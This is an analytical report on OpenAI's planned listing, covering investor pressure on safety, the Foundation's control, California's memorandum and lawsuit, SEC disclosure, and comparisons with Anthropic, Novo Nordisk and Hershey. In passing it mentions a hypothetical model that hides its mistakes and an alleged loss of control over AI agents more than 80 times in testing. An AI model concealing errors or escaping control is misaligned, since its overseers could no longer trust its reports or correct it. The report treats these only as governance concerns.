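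The claim about investors' preferences is weaker than it looks, because many investors own shares in nearly every large company. In the earlier example of three extra months of testing, OpenAI Group loses a net $1.5 billion and everyone else gains $4.5 billion. An index fund that holds the whole market loses money if an accident at OpenAI damages other companies. If more than a third of the $4.5 billion would go to those companies, the fund should want the tests. In practice, index funds seldom campaign on such questions, and the traders who set the daily share price mostly care only about OpenAI.

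Managers do not always do what investors want. OpenAI paused training in August and shelved a model in September, while it was preparing to list and needed money, and Brockman told staff to resist some pressures. However, he also changed the company's main measure in anticipation of "increasing scrutiny on our business metrics", months before public investors could apply any.

Directors can resist investor pressure by citing the safety clause, which Not For Private Gain calls the most important of the 20 concessions the attorneys general obtained. Employees can resist too. Lovely showed that employees made Brockman retreat over his political donations. Neither defense is much use against a long series of small decisions, such as hiring fewer testers.

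Even if all four premises are true, they show only that investors will push OpenAI to be less careful. Blaming the listing also requires showing that public investors would push harder than private ones do, which is the most doubtful part of the argument. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied 90% of the money in the March round. Amazon sells computing power and Nvidia sells chips, so both gain when OpenAI builds faster. Investors from the United Arab Emirates were likely to be the largest backers of the autumn round, which would also give OpenAI an option to lease computing capacity in the region. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reports that sources described that round as an "opportunistic" bridge to a listing. Once listed, OpenAI could raise money from thousands of investors, so it would have less to fear from any one of them.

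After a listing, OpenAI's existing backers would still own their shares and would still sell it chips and computing power. A private backer can hear a confidential explanation for a delay and can't easily sell its shares the next day. A listing would therefore probably make OpenAI less vulnerable to an ultimatum from one powerful investor, but more sensitive to how each ordinary decision affects its revenue.

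### A flagship model held back three weeks before a quarter ends

Suppose OpenAI Group has been public for a year, with annual revenue of $50 billion and a market value of $1.25 trillion. Analysts expect its next flagship model to add $10 billion a year in revenue. On the planned release date, three weeks before the quarter ends, the Safety and Security Committee sees evidence that the model hides its mistakes, so the committee delays the release by six weeks. Investors start to fear that a tenth of OpenAI's existing revenue will move to competitors permanently.

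| | Effect of the delay |
|---|---|
| Revenue this quarter | $0.6 billion, or about 4%, below the forecast |
| Revenue over the whole six weeks | $1.2 billion late or lost |
| Share price | Down 10%, which removes $125 billion of value |
| Pay | $2 million of unvested stock becomes $1.8 million; recruits need 11% more shares |
| Next fundraising | $50 billion costs 4.3% of the company instead of 3.8% |

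The revenue lost during the delay is tiny for a company of this size. Almost all of the fall in its value comes from investors' fear that it will keep losing revenue. OpenAI Group is worth 25 times its annual revenue in this example, so every $1 billion a year that investors think it has lost for good takes $25 billion off its value. If they believed that customers would wait, the price should hardly move. The company therefore has more to gain from explaining the delay convincingly than from shortening it, but the true explanation, that the model hides its mistakes, may alarm customers as well.

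Selling shares at the lower price would cost the existing owners about $5 billion if the price later recovered, over four times the revenue at stake. Unless OpenAI had a large enough cash reserve to wait for the recovery, it would have to sell at that price or cut spending, and its executives would take that into account when planning the next release.

Private investors have already scaled back their commitments to an OpenAI funding round. They did so in the two months after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the last days of September 2026, while its annualized revenue stayed flat. Press reports attribute this to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's finances and the fall in AI stocks. Nobody has shown that shelving the model contributed, which is hard to determine without a daily share price.

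In the imagined case, the safety clause should protect the delay, because it bars OpenAI Group's directors from considering any of the losses in the table. It would give the next model less protection. Executives who want to avoid missing another forecast this way could schedule releases for the first month of a quarter, leaving time for a delay before the results are due. They could also shorten the testing, perhaps without asking the board.

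## Who can enforce the mission after a listing

If OpenAI's executives shortened a model's testing to please investors, most of the people put at risk would have no right to sue and would depend on the attorneys general to defend the mission. Several others can take OpenAI to court, but most would be protecting interests other than the mission.

| Enforcer | Whom it protects | What it can demand | Where its power stops |
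|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | The public, as the charity's beneficiaries | That the Foundation serve the mission and keep its 2025 promises | They get notice of major changes but have to persuade a court to stop them |
| Other states and federal consumer regulators | Users and residents | Safe products and honest marketing | They have no say over the charity |
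| SEC | Investors | Complete and accurate disclosure | It does not judge whether OpenAI serves the mission |
| Stockholders | Mostly their own investment | That directors balance the mission against other interests | Courts defer to almost any sensible balance |
| Founders and donors | The purpose of their gifts | That the charity use the money as promised | Most have no right to sue, and time limits apply |

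### The 2025 agreements as contracts

The California Attorney General's memorandum is a 28-paragraph contract dated 27 October 2025, the day before the recapitalization closed. Elizabeth Kim, a senior assistant attorney general, signed for California. Renny Hwang signed for the Foundation, the charity that oversees the company, despite being deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, the company's operating business.

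The contract has no end date, and neither side can terminate it without the other's written consent, so OpenAI can't end it alone after a listing. But a future attorney general could agree to end it, and California elects its attorney general every four years.

Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose jurisdiction both sides accepted. The Foundation is a Delaware corporation, and courts usually apply the law of a corporation's home state to its internal affairs. In a May 2025 letter to Attorney General Rob Bonta, OpenAI (2025) denied breaching any charitable trust and did not concede the extent of California's authority. The memorandum gives Bonta a contract he can enforce in a local court without first having to win the argument over that authority.

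The memorandum contains no penalties. If the Foundation broke a promise, Bonta would have to ask a judge to order it to comply. Bonta kept all of the office's existing powers. He agreed not to object to the recapitalization on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts.

Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of California nonprofits, has taken up the possibility that OpenAI withheld information from the attorneys general. According to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), the coalition wrote to Bonta in May 2026 that evidence from Musk's trial justified reexamining the deal. It cited text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives, which it said raised the question of whether Microsoft had hand-picked the board. It also asked Bonta to have an independent expert value the Foundation's assets before the listing. The coalition can't show that OpenAI withheld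 anything, because only OpenAI and the two attorneys general know what OpenAI handed over, but Bonta's office could check quickly.

### Whether the memorandum binds OpenAI Group

The memorandum's terms apply only to its parties, the attorney general and the Foundation. But in many of its promises, the Foundation committed OpenAI Group, which it controls, to do things such as publish an annual report. If the company refused, the attorney general's claim under the memorandum would be against the Foundation, which would then have to pressure the company's directors or replace them.

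California could argue that OpenAI Group is bound too, since the memorandum defines "OpenAI" as the Foundation "together with its subsidiaries". But the memorandum defines the parties more narrowly, and Hwang signed only on the Foundation's behalf. Whether the company itself is bound hardly matters while the same people run both organizations and the company has no public stockholders. After a listing, a stockholder might ask the company's directors why they are spending money to keep a promise the company never made. Bonta could remove the doubt by asking OpenAI Group to sign the memorandum before it lists.

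### Whether a listing triggers the 21-day notice

The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control of OpenAI Group, a change to the company's mission, an amendment that takes away the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or otherwise materially reduces the rights of Class N, or a move of either headquarters out of California. A listing is not among these events, and it would not be a change of control as long as the Foundation still appointed the board.

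The new certificate that OpenAI Group will probably adopt for the listing could still trigger notice, depending on what is in it.

| Change in the new certificate | Does the Foundation have to approve it? | Does California get 21 days' notice? |
|---|---|---|
| More shares with no vote on directors | No | No |
| A new class of shares that votes on directors | Yes | Only if it takes away the Foundation's sole right to appoint or materially reduces Class N's rights |
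| A date on which Class N expires | Yes | Yes |
| A different mission | Yes | Yes |
| The same mission without the safety clause | Yes | Unclear |

The last row shows a gap in the drafting. The safety clause is in the same article of the certificate as the mission, but a lawyer could argue that deleting it leaves the mission unchanged, so no notice is due. Bonta would answer that, under another paragraph of the memorandum, the certificate "contains" the clause. OpenAI might reply that this only described the certificate as it stood in October 2025. A court would probably side with Bonta, because he would have had little reason to negotiate for a safeguard that OpenAI could delete a week later, but without notice he might learn of the deletion from the news.

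Delaware's terms may not fill the gap. In its public summary, the Delaware Department of Justice described a right to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which would surely include dropping the safety clause. However, Not For Private Gain, citing the full statement, lists the same triggers for notice as California's, except the one about headquarters.

If the new certificate ended Class N after seven years, the Foundation would have to send Bonta all the material facts, and the 21 days wouldn't start until it had. Bonta could hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The memorandum doesn't give him a veto, so he would have to sue to block the change, presumably arguing that the Foundation's directors had breached their duty to the mission.

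In the weeks before a listing, however, the threat of such a lawsuit would be almost as effective as a veto. OpenAI Group would have to disclose it to prospective investors, and the banks selling the shares would want it settled first. After the listing, a judge would be much more reluctant to change the terms on which thousands of people had bought shares. The attorneys general therefore have the most influence over OpenAI's structure before the listing.

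### The annual report on the mission

Under the memorandum, OpenAI Group is to publish "fully public reports at least annually" that show progress toward the mission. The first was due around late October 2026, a year after the recapitalization. OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December.

In the memorandum, *annually* most naturally means within a year, and a company preparing to list should be good at meeting reporting deadlines. OpenAI could still say that it isn't late, because the memorandum sets no date and a company might reasonably wait for the end of its financial year. Delaware law is even less strict, requiring a public benefit corporation to send its stockholders a statement on its public benefit only every two years.

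The delay matters because outsiders can't check most of OpenAI's commitments. When Not For Private Gain reviewed all 20 in September, it could confirm compliance with only five. It presumed compliance with another eight, mostly because it had seen no sign of a breach. For example, the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee is supposed to be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people at the company are supposed to be available every quarter, but nobody outside knows whether they meet. The campaign listed eight subjects for the first annual report to cover, several of them about the safety committee.

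The report doesn't have to cover any of those subjects, and because it is meant to "demonstrate" progress, it could easily become promotional. Still, a breach of this promise would be the easiest to prove, because anyone can see when a report is missing. If neither attorney general insists on a missing report, OpenAI has little reason to expect them to enforce the vaguer promises.

### California's investigation and lawsuit

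Bonta has been willing to confront OpenAI over safety. In July 2026, Aguilar and Bracy of Eyes on OpenAI wrote that Bonta's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation of the company in response to their public records request. Their article appeared the day after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, so the investigation probably began over something else. California's public records law lets the office withhold its investigation files, so the investigation also gives the office a reason to keep its dealings with OpenAI secret.

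Bonta's office opened an investigation of the break-in itself in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). California sued OpenAI on 16 November (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026).

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and OpenAI Group. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate monitoring and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling by answering subpoenas with blog posts, redacted messages and "a smattering of publicly available information".

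When OpenAI restructured, Bonta announced concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). Just over a year later, he accused OpenAI of "time and again prioritizing growth and rapid development over safety". OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial. But Bonta had a right to quarterly meetings with the company's senior staff, so the meetings either did not reveal the alleged problem or did not fix it.

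The two laws in the complaint's title forbid unfair business practices and public nuisances. They apply to any company, whether or not a charity controls it, and they let California sue OpenAI Group directly instead of working through the Foundation. An injunction could require specific safeguards during testing, which the memorandum does not. Fines would matter less than an injunction. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so 10,000 violations would cost OpenAI at most $25 million, or about four and a half hours of revenue. Any fine the Foundation paid would also come out of money meant for charity.

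Other officials are pursuing OpenAI on behalf of its users. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that 42 state attorneys general were investigating user safety, data practices and child protection. Florida's attorney general accused OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings (Fortune, 2026). In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Any of these cases might make OpenAI's products safer, but none would help if the Foundation gave up control of the company, because these officials have no authority over the charity's purpose.

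### What the SEC can demand

The SEC requires companies to tell investors the truth. Its staff read a draft registration statement, send the company questions, and normally let the sale go ahead once the disclosures are good enough. If OpenAI Group disclosed that the Foundation might abandon the mission the day after the listing, the SEC would not object as long as the disclosure was clear and accurate.

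Critics of OpenAI have nevertheless turned to the SEC. Eyes on OpenAI asked the agency to make the company disclose every risk arising from its governance and the possible cost to investors. Aguilar and Bracy argue that the SEC has a duty to "pause or condition" the listing until OpenAI does so.

The request for disclosure is sound, but some of the arguments for it are overstated:

- Aguilar and Bracy write that the Foundation has sole authority over safety and security decisions. In fact OpenAI Group's directors make many of those decisions themselves, subject to the safety clause and the Foundation's committee. They are right that the certificate does not define such decisions.
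- Their complaint that no independent appraiser confirmed fair value leaves out Moelis, an investment bank that Delaware hired to analyze the deal. But Delaware has not published what Moelis concluded, and California relied on OpenAI's own representation that the terms were fair.
- The SEC can hold up a listing over incomplete disclosure, but not because it dislikes the company's structure.

The coalition's approach could also backfire. It wants a strong charity in control, but it tells investors that this control is a "structural liability". Investors who believe this may press for a sunset clause on Class N.

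Aguilar and Bracy also warn that the SEC has proposed to require less disclosure for higher-valued listings, under the slogan "Make IPOs Great Again". This would be a change because the main existing concessions are for companies with less than $1.235 billion in annual revenue, and OpenAI has about 40 times that. Those concessions mostly let companies provide fewer years of audited accounts and less detail on executives' pay. If the SEC extended similar ones to giant companies, outsiders would learn less about OpenAI's finances, but they would probably still be able to read its certificate. A company also remains liable for misleading investors even if it has to disclose less.

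In May, ten state attorneys general asked the SEC to vet OpenAI's filings carefully because Altman has invested in companies that do business with it. They wrote that state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" of the shares, since many funds hold whatever is in a stock index (Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026)). One of them, McCuskey, told Columbia Gorge News that the aim was to protect public employees' retirement money from fraud. That is a good reason to look into Altman's investments, but it has little to do with whether AGI benefits humanity.

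### What the registration statement would reveal

A public S-1 would answer many of the questions that OpenAI has left open.

| Subject | What outsiders know now | What the S-1 should show |
|---|---|---|
| Votes of each class of shares | Fragments quoted in official documents | The full certificate |
| Any expiry date for Class N | Nothing | The new certificate, or a description of it |
| The Foundation's warrant | Its value in a tax filing | The number of shares and the price |
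| The safety committee's contract | That the memorandum requires one | The contract, perhaps with parts blacked out |
| Large stockholders | Press reports and estimates | Everyone with more than 5% of a voting class, plus directors and top executives |
| Independence of directors | OpenAI's own label | Which directors qualify, and which relationships the board considered |
| Directors' side deals | Evidence from Musk's trial | Most deals above $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest |

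The last row could be the most embarrassing. *OpenAI Report Card*, drawing on trial documents and press reports, describes OpenAI's $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker whose shares Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all own. It puts Altman's holdings in about nine companies that deal with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. D'Angelo sits on the safety committee, so his investments matter to the public for reasons beyond the stock price. If building faster requires more Cerebras chips, he gains a little when OpenAI speeds up.

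An S-1 would disclose much less about how the Foundation uses its powers. No SEC rule requires a company to publish the minutes of its parent's safety committee, list the models that the committee delayed, or reveal what the committee heard about an incident and when. OpenAI would have to disclose these things only if leaving them out made the rest of the filing misleading, or if they were important enough to affect an investor's decision.

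Companies and investors often disagree about where that line falls. SOC Investment Group, which advises union pension funds, complained that SpaceX's amended S-1 of 3 June did not disclose that most of the co-founders of its AI business, xAI, had left (Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*). OpenAI could similarly fail to disclose the departures of its safety researchers.

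What OpenAI says in its registration statement will carry more legal weight than a blog post. If the statement is misleading, people who buy shares under it can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. They can also sue its directors, who have to show that they checked the facts with reasonable care. A director who signs a statement that the committee can stop any release therefore has a personal reason to find out whether that is true. The SEC also publishes its staff's questions and the company's answers, usually about a month after the sale.

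### Stockholders who want more safety, and stockholders who want less

Only stockholders can sue OpenAI Group's directors for failing to balance the mission against other interests. Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law limits this right to stockholders who own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. For a listed company, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

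At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 2% of OpenAI Group's shares is worth $25 billion, so at present only a handful of giant investors could bring such a case alone. After a listing, $2 million of shares would be enough. Many employees would own that much, and a hundred safety advocates could reach it by buying $20,000 each. They would probably have to buy the shares before the decision they object to, because stockholders who sue on a company's behalf must normally have owned shares when the decision was made.

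They would then almost certainly lose, because the safe harbor protects almost any sensible balance. Their best chance would be a case under the safety clause.

The $2 million minimum may not apply to such a case. Section 367 covers lawsuits to enforce the balancing requirement, and a stockholder could argue that the safety clause is a separate rule, which anyone with a single share may enforce. OpenAI Group's lawyers would reply that the clause is a form of balancing, which is also the best argument that it is valid. If they won, the clause would be more likely to be valid, but the minimum would make it harder to enforce.

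The Foundation owns more than a fifth of the company, so it meets any ownership threshold for suing. It could sue OpenAI Group's directors for neglecting the mission, but nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board and would be deciding whether to sue themselves.

Most people with $2 million of OpenAI stock will want its price to rise, and section 367 is just as useful to them. An investor could claim that the board had given profit too little weight, for instance by keeping a costly free version of ChatGPT. This case would be about as hopeless as the advocates' case, for the same reason.

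Investors might do better by suing the Foundation. Under Delaware law, a stockholder who controls a company may not use that control to enrich itself unfairly at other stockholders' expense. Suppose the Foundation used its right to free support from OpenAI Group to demand computing power worth $2 billion a year for testing the company's models. Public stockholders, who own well over half of the company in this example, could complain that the Foundation was taking more than $1 billion a year of their money. The Foundation would answer that the arrangement existed before they bought their shares and that the S-1 described it. It would probably win if the S-1 had been clear about the cost, but the prospect of a lawsuit might still make it ask for less.

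### Musk's lawsuit and other donors

Donors to a charity usually have no right to sue over how it uses their money unless they reserved that right when they gave. Musk, an early OpenAI donor, sued anyway, and a jury rejected his $150 billion lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

Musk lost because he sued too late, so the verdict did not decide whether OpenAI's early promises created a charitable trust, or whether turning the business into an ordinary profit-making company breached one. Other early donors who sued over these questions would face the same timing problem. A federal appeal often takes more than a year, and if one is pending when OpenAI Group lists, the company will have to describe it in the S-1.

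The verdict does not bind the attorneys general, who were not parties to the case. California's attorney general has ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets, so a claim about the 2025 recapitalization could come as late as 2035. A claim is unlikely while Bonta stands by the agreement, but the memorandum reserves the right to bring one, and a later attorney general might discover that OpenAI had withheld something important.

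Musk's case did more to inform the public about OpenAI than to help him. The trial produced Kolter's testimony that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay, Taylor's description of the Foundation as a grantmaking organization, and much of the evidence about Altman's investments, none of which OpenAI had volunteered. Musk had a weak claim as a donor but a great deal of money, and the public learned more about the Foundation's oversight from his case than from the 2025 agreements.

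### Whether the added disclosure is worth the added lawsuits

The best argument that a listing would help enforce the mission is that it would give the attorneys general information they need to act. California says it struggled to get information out of OpenAI even with subpoenas. A listed company has to disclose much more and can be held liable in court for what it says. Journalists and campaigners would read the disclosures closely and tell the attorneys general what they found.

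The opposing argument is that public investors would become a second group with legal claims, and would be better equipped to pursue them. Law firms will compete to represent misled investors for a share of the settlement, but proving that OpenAI neglected its mission earns no such fee. Executives and their lawyers will focus most on the lawsuits they expect to face.

Investors' claims over safety decisions look manageable, because the safety clause gives directors a good answer to anyone who complains that a delay cost them money. Frank disclosure would strengthen that answer. If the S-1 warns that OpenAI may withhold its most profitable model for a year, investors who buy anyway can hardly claim that nobody told them. OpenAI will be tempted to soften the warning, since a blunt one would lower the share price. The SEC has no interest in the mission, but it could help protect it by pressing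 for a frank warning.

Disclosure would do much less in an emergency. Suppose the committee halts a model, OpenAI Group releases it anyway, and the Foundation's board supports the company. The share price rises, so most investors have no complaint. The SEC can act only if the company misled someone. A stockholder might ask a court to enforce the safety clause, but would first have to learn about the halt. The attorneys general could go to court within days, but the memorandum doesn't require anyone to tell them that the company has overridden the committee. They could ask for such a requirement now, while OpenAI still wants their goodwill for the listing.

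## How similar companies have fared on the stock market

No listed company closely matches OpenAI Group. Anthropic has the same business and legal form, but no charity controls it. Charities do control the drugmaker Novo Nordisk and the chocolate maker Hershey, but neither charity has much reason to keep its company's best product off the market. Etsy, an online marketplace, listed with social commitments that its directors could drop at any time. Each company is therefore only a partial guide to how a listing would affect the Foundation's control and the mission.

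### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it competes with OpenAI for customers, researchers and computing power. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of common stock, only one of which the public can buy.

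| Class | Who holds it | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters |
| N | Mostly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% on general matters |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the directors |
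| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's filings both describe a share class called Class N, but OpenAI's carries the power to appoint the whole board, while Anthropic's carries almost no votes.

The founders' Class F share works differently from Meta's super-voting shares. New stock cannot dilute it, and the founders would keep their 50.1% even if they gave away nearly all their other shares. Unless most of the founders agree on how to vote it, its votes follow those of the Class A holders. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has included fewer than three of them for 90 days.

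### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the company's nearest equivalent to the OpenAI Foundation. It elects and removes four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three. The number of directors the trust could elect increased gradually (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023), depending on how much time had passed and how much money the company had raised (Anthropic, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*).

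The trust is supposed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. At the time of the filing it had four: the global health executive Neil Shah, who chairs it; the national security specialist Richard Fontaine; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. None of them sits on Anthropic's board. The trustees elect their successors, but the founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

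The trust has not always used all its power. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the four board seats the trust fills was vacant in early October, and Dario Amodei, a founder and the chief executive, could break a tied vote. The trust had therefore chosen three of the six directors then serving, and if the board had split evenly, Amodei would have made the decision. The trust could have prevented this by filling the seat.

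Accounts differ on what else the trust can do. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the trust can stop company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the registration statement, the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Both accounts can be right if the trust must consent to a few structural changes but has no say over products. Frazier found nothing in the prospectus that clearly assigned the final decision on releasing a dangerous model.

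### How Anthropic's trust can lose its power

The Class T share has no expiry date. Under the certificate in force before the listing, converting it into ordinary stock required approval from the trust and from large majorities of several classes of stockholders. But loops expected the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published, to contain another way for stockholders to dissolve the trust.

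When Anthropic created its trust, it let very large majorities of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement, explaining that the design was experimental. After reading the registration statement, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Public investors cannot do this alone, so they are less of a threat to the trustees' power than the people who run the company.

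Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, once the Class F share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so that nobody can replace the whole board in a single year. If an outsider somehow acquired the Class T share, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, though these leave them free to weigh profit heavily.

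### What Anthropic tells investors about safety

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" and links the company's legal form to its commitment to AI safety. It then lists the three interests that directors must balance, but does not commit the company to putting safety before profit.

In the body of the filing, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also tells Class A holders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a stockholder vote.

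Mowshowitz, who is usually sympathetic to safety concerns, thought the filing played down the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce it. On his reading, Anthropic will not slow its most advanced research unless the rest of the industry does too. The company also tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails to use AI to speed up AI development. One would expect Anthropic to sound as normal as possible in a legal document for people deciding whether to buy shares. But Anthropic will find a long voluntary pause harder to explain after telling investors that it must not fall behind.

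Anthropic has also committed to buying $895.4 billion of computing power, according to its amended filing, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. Like OpenAI's spending on data centers, these contracts make any later pause more expensive.

Because of the safety clause, OpenAI would have to give its investors a harsher warning than Anthropic did.

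### The trust and the Foundation compared

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it appoints | All nine | Four of seven |
| Its members on the company's board | Nine of 11 | None |
| Financial stake in the company | About 22%, plus a warrant | None |
| Power over a model release | Its committee can halt one | None that is publicly known |
| Directors' duty on safety | Consider only the mission | Balance three interests |
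| Founders' special votes | None known | 50.1% on general matters |
| Ending its powers against its will | Public documents show no way for stockholders to do this | Founders and employees together can, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Public agreement with an attorney general | Yes, with California | None known |

The OpenAI Foundation has much stronger legal powers than Anthropic's trust. The trust's members are better placed to use such powers, at least in the narrow sense that they do not sit on the board they oversee and lose nothing when the share price falls. The Foundation could gain the same advantage by changing who sits on its board. Giving the trust the Foundation's powers would be harder, because Anthropic's founders would have to agree to weaken their own position.

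Anthropic counts as a controlled company under stock exchange rules, and OpenAI almost certainly would too. Anthropic has used the exemption that comes with this status to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. The California memorandum would not let OpenAI do the same with one of its own executives.

### How investors priced Anthropic

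There is no sign that Anthropic's investors demanded a discount for having so little power. The company priced its shares above the expected range, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They closed that day at just over $97, while American stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

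The price slipped afterwards but stayed above $83. On 27 November, eight days after trading began, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, sold 830,000 shares for about $75 million, at average prices of about $90 and $92 (Rao 2026, *SEC Form 4*). At least one senior person at Anthropic therefore did not have to wait the 180 days that companies often impose before selling, and OpenAI's employees may hope for similar terms.

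Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), more than the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. The banks then bought the extra shares that Anthropic had offered them, which brought the total to $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, paid another $26 billion for non-voting stock, which was 22% of all the money raised. Three companies supplied 90% of OpenAI's private round in March, so the comparison supports the view that a listing makes a company less dependent on a few powerful backers.

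At least one analysis before the listing covered governance. In *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), PitchBook scored it at 8.0 but thought the filing could move the score anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard. Its open questions included whether the founders would get special voting control and whether the trust would keep its status. PitchBook also considered Anthropic's structure simpler than that of OpenAI, which has several entities, so OpenAI may have more to explain.

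A rough comparison of prices does not show that investors pay less for public shares that come without control. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so investors paid about 22 times annualized revenue at the offering price and 26 times at the first day's close. OpenAI's latest private valuation, $1.25 trillion, is about 25 times its annualized revenue. The two companies have different costs and growth rates, and both have unusual governance, so the comparison cannot show what either would be worth if ordinary stockholders were in charge, and a 10% discount for governance could easily go undetected.

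Past returns give investors little reason to insist on votes. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Special voting rights probably did not cause the difference, because founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand them.

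Anthropic's listing is good evidence that OpenAI could sell shares without weakening Class N. But the listing is only weeks old, and investors have not yet seen the trust's directors give up a large profit for safety. They may have paid full price because they expect the directors never to do so.

### Novo Nordisk's foundation replaces a board

Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, is a listed company controlled by a foundation. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns a holding company, Novo Holdings, which has about 28% of Novo Nordisk's shares but 77% of the votes. Novo Holdings has this many votes because it holds all the A shares, each of which carries ten times as many votes as the B shares that trade in Copenhagen and New York. The foundation's charter forbids it to sell the A shares.

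A foundation that held only A shares would need to own more than one eleventh of the company, or about 9%, to have a majority of the votes, while OpenAI's Class N has no such threshold.

By the autumn of 2025 Novo Nordisk had lost about two thirds of its market value in little more than a year, as its American rival Eli Lilly took the lead in weight-loss drugs. The company had announced in May that its chief executive would step down, and a successor took over in August. The foundation then asked for far-reaching changes to the board, and the board offered more gradual ones. On 21 October the chair, Helge Lund, and the six other independent directors said they would leave. On 14 November shareholders elected a new board with Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk who already chaired the foundation, as chair.

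The foundation replaced most of the board of one of Europe's largest companies in just over three weeks, although it owned little more than a quarter of the shares. Other investors could object, but they did not have the votes to stop it. The case suggests that a charity's control does not have to become a formality after a listing. OpenAI's Foundation could act even faster, since it can appoint directors without a stockholder meeting.

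The foundation's reasons are less encouraging for the mission. It thought the old board had responded too slowly to changes in the American market, and it acted as a disappointed large investor would. This was proper, because one of its two purposes is to provide a stable basis for the Novo companies' business, alongside supporting science and humanitarian work. The OpenAI Foundation has no duty to make OpenAI Group prosper for its own sake, but it also holds most of its wealth in one company. If the share price fell by two thirds, its directors would come under similar pressure, and they could use the same power to replace OpenAI Group directors who had been too cautious.

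The episode also brought Novo Nordisk closer to OpenAI's arrangement, in which one person chairs both boards. Novo Nordisk's independent board had been able to disagree openly with the foundation, so investors learned of the dispute. If nearly the same people sit on both boards, they can settle such a dispute in private, or it may never arise.

### Hershey and the attorney general

Hershey is the closest American precedent. The chocolate maker Milton Hershey gave his controlling stake to a charitable trust in 1918 to support a school for orphans. In 2002 the trust owned about 31% of the company and had 77% of the votes. More than half of the trust's money was in Hershey stock, which is risky for a school, so the trust's board decided to look for a buyer for the whole company. The plan became public in July.

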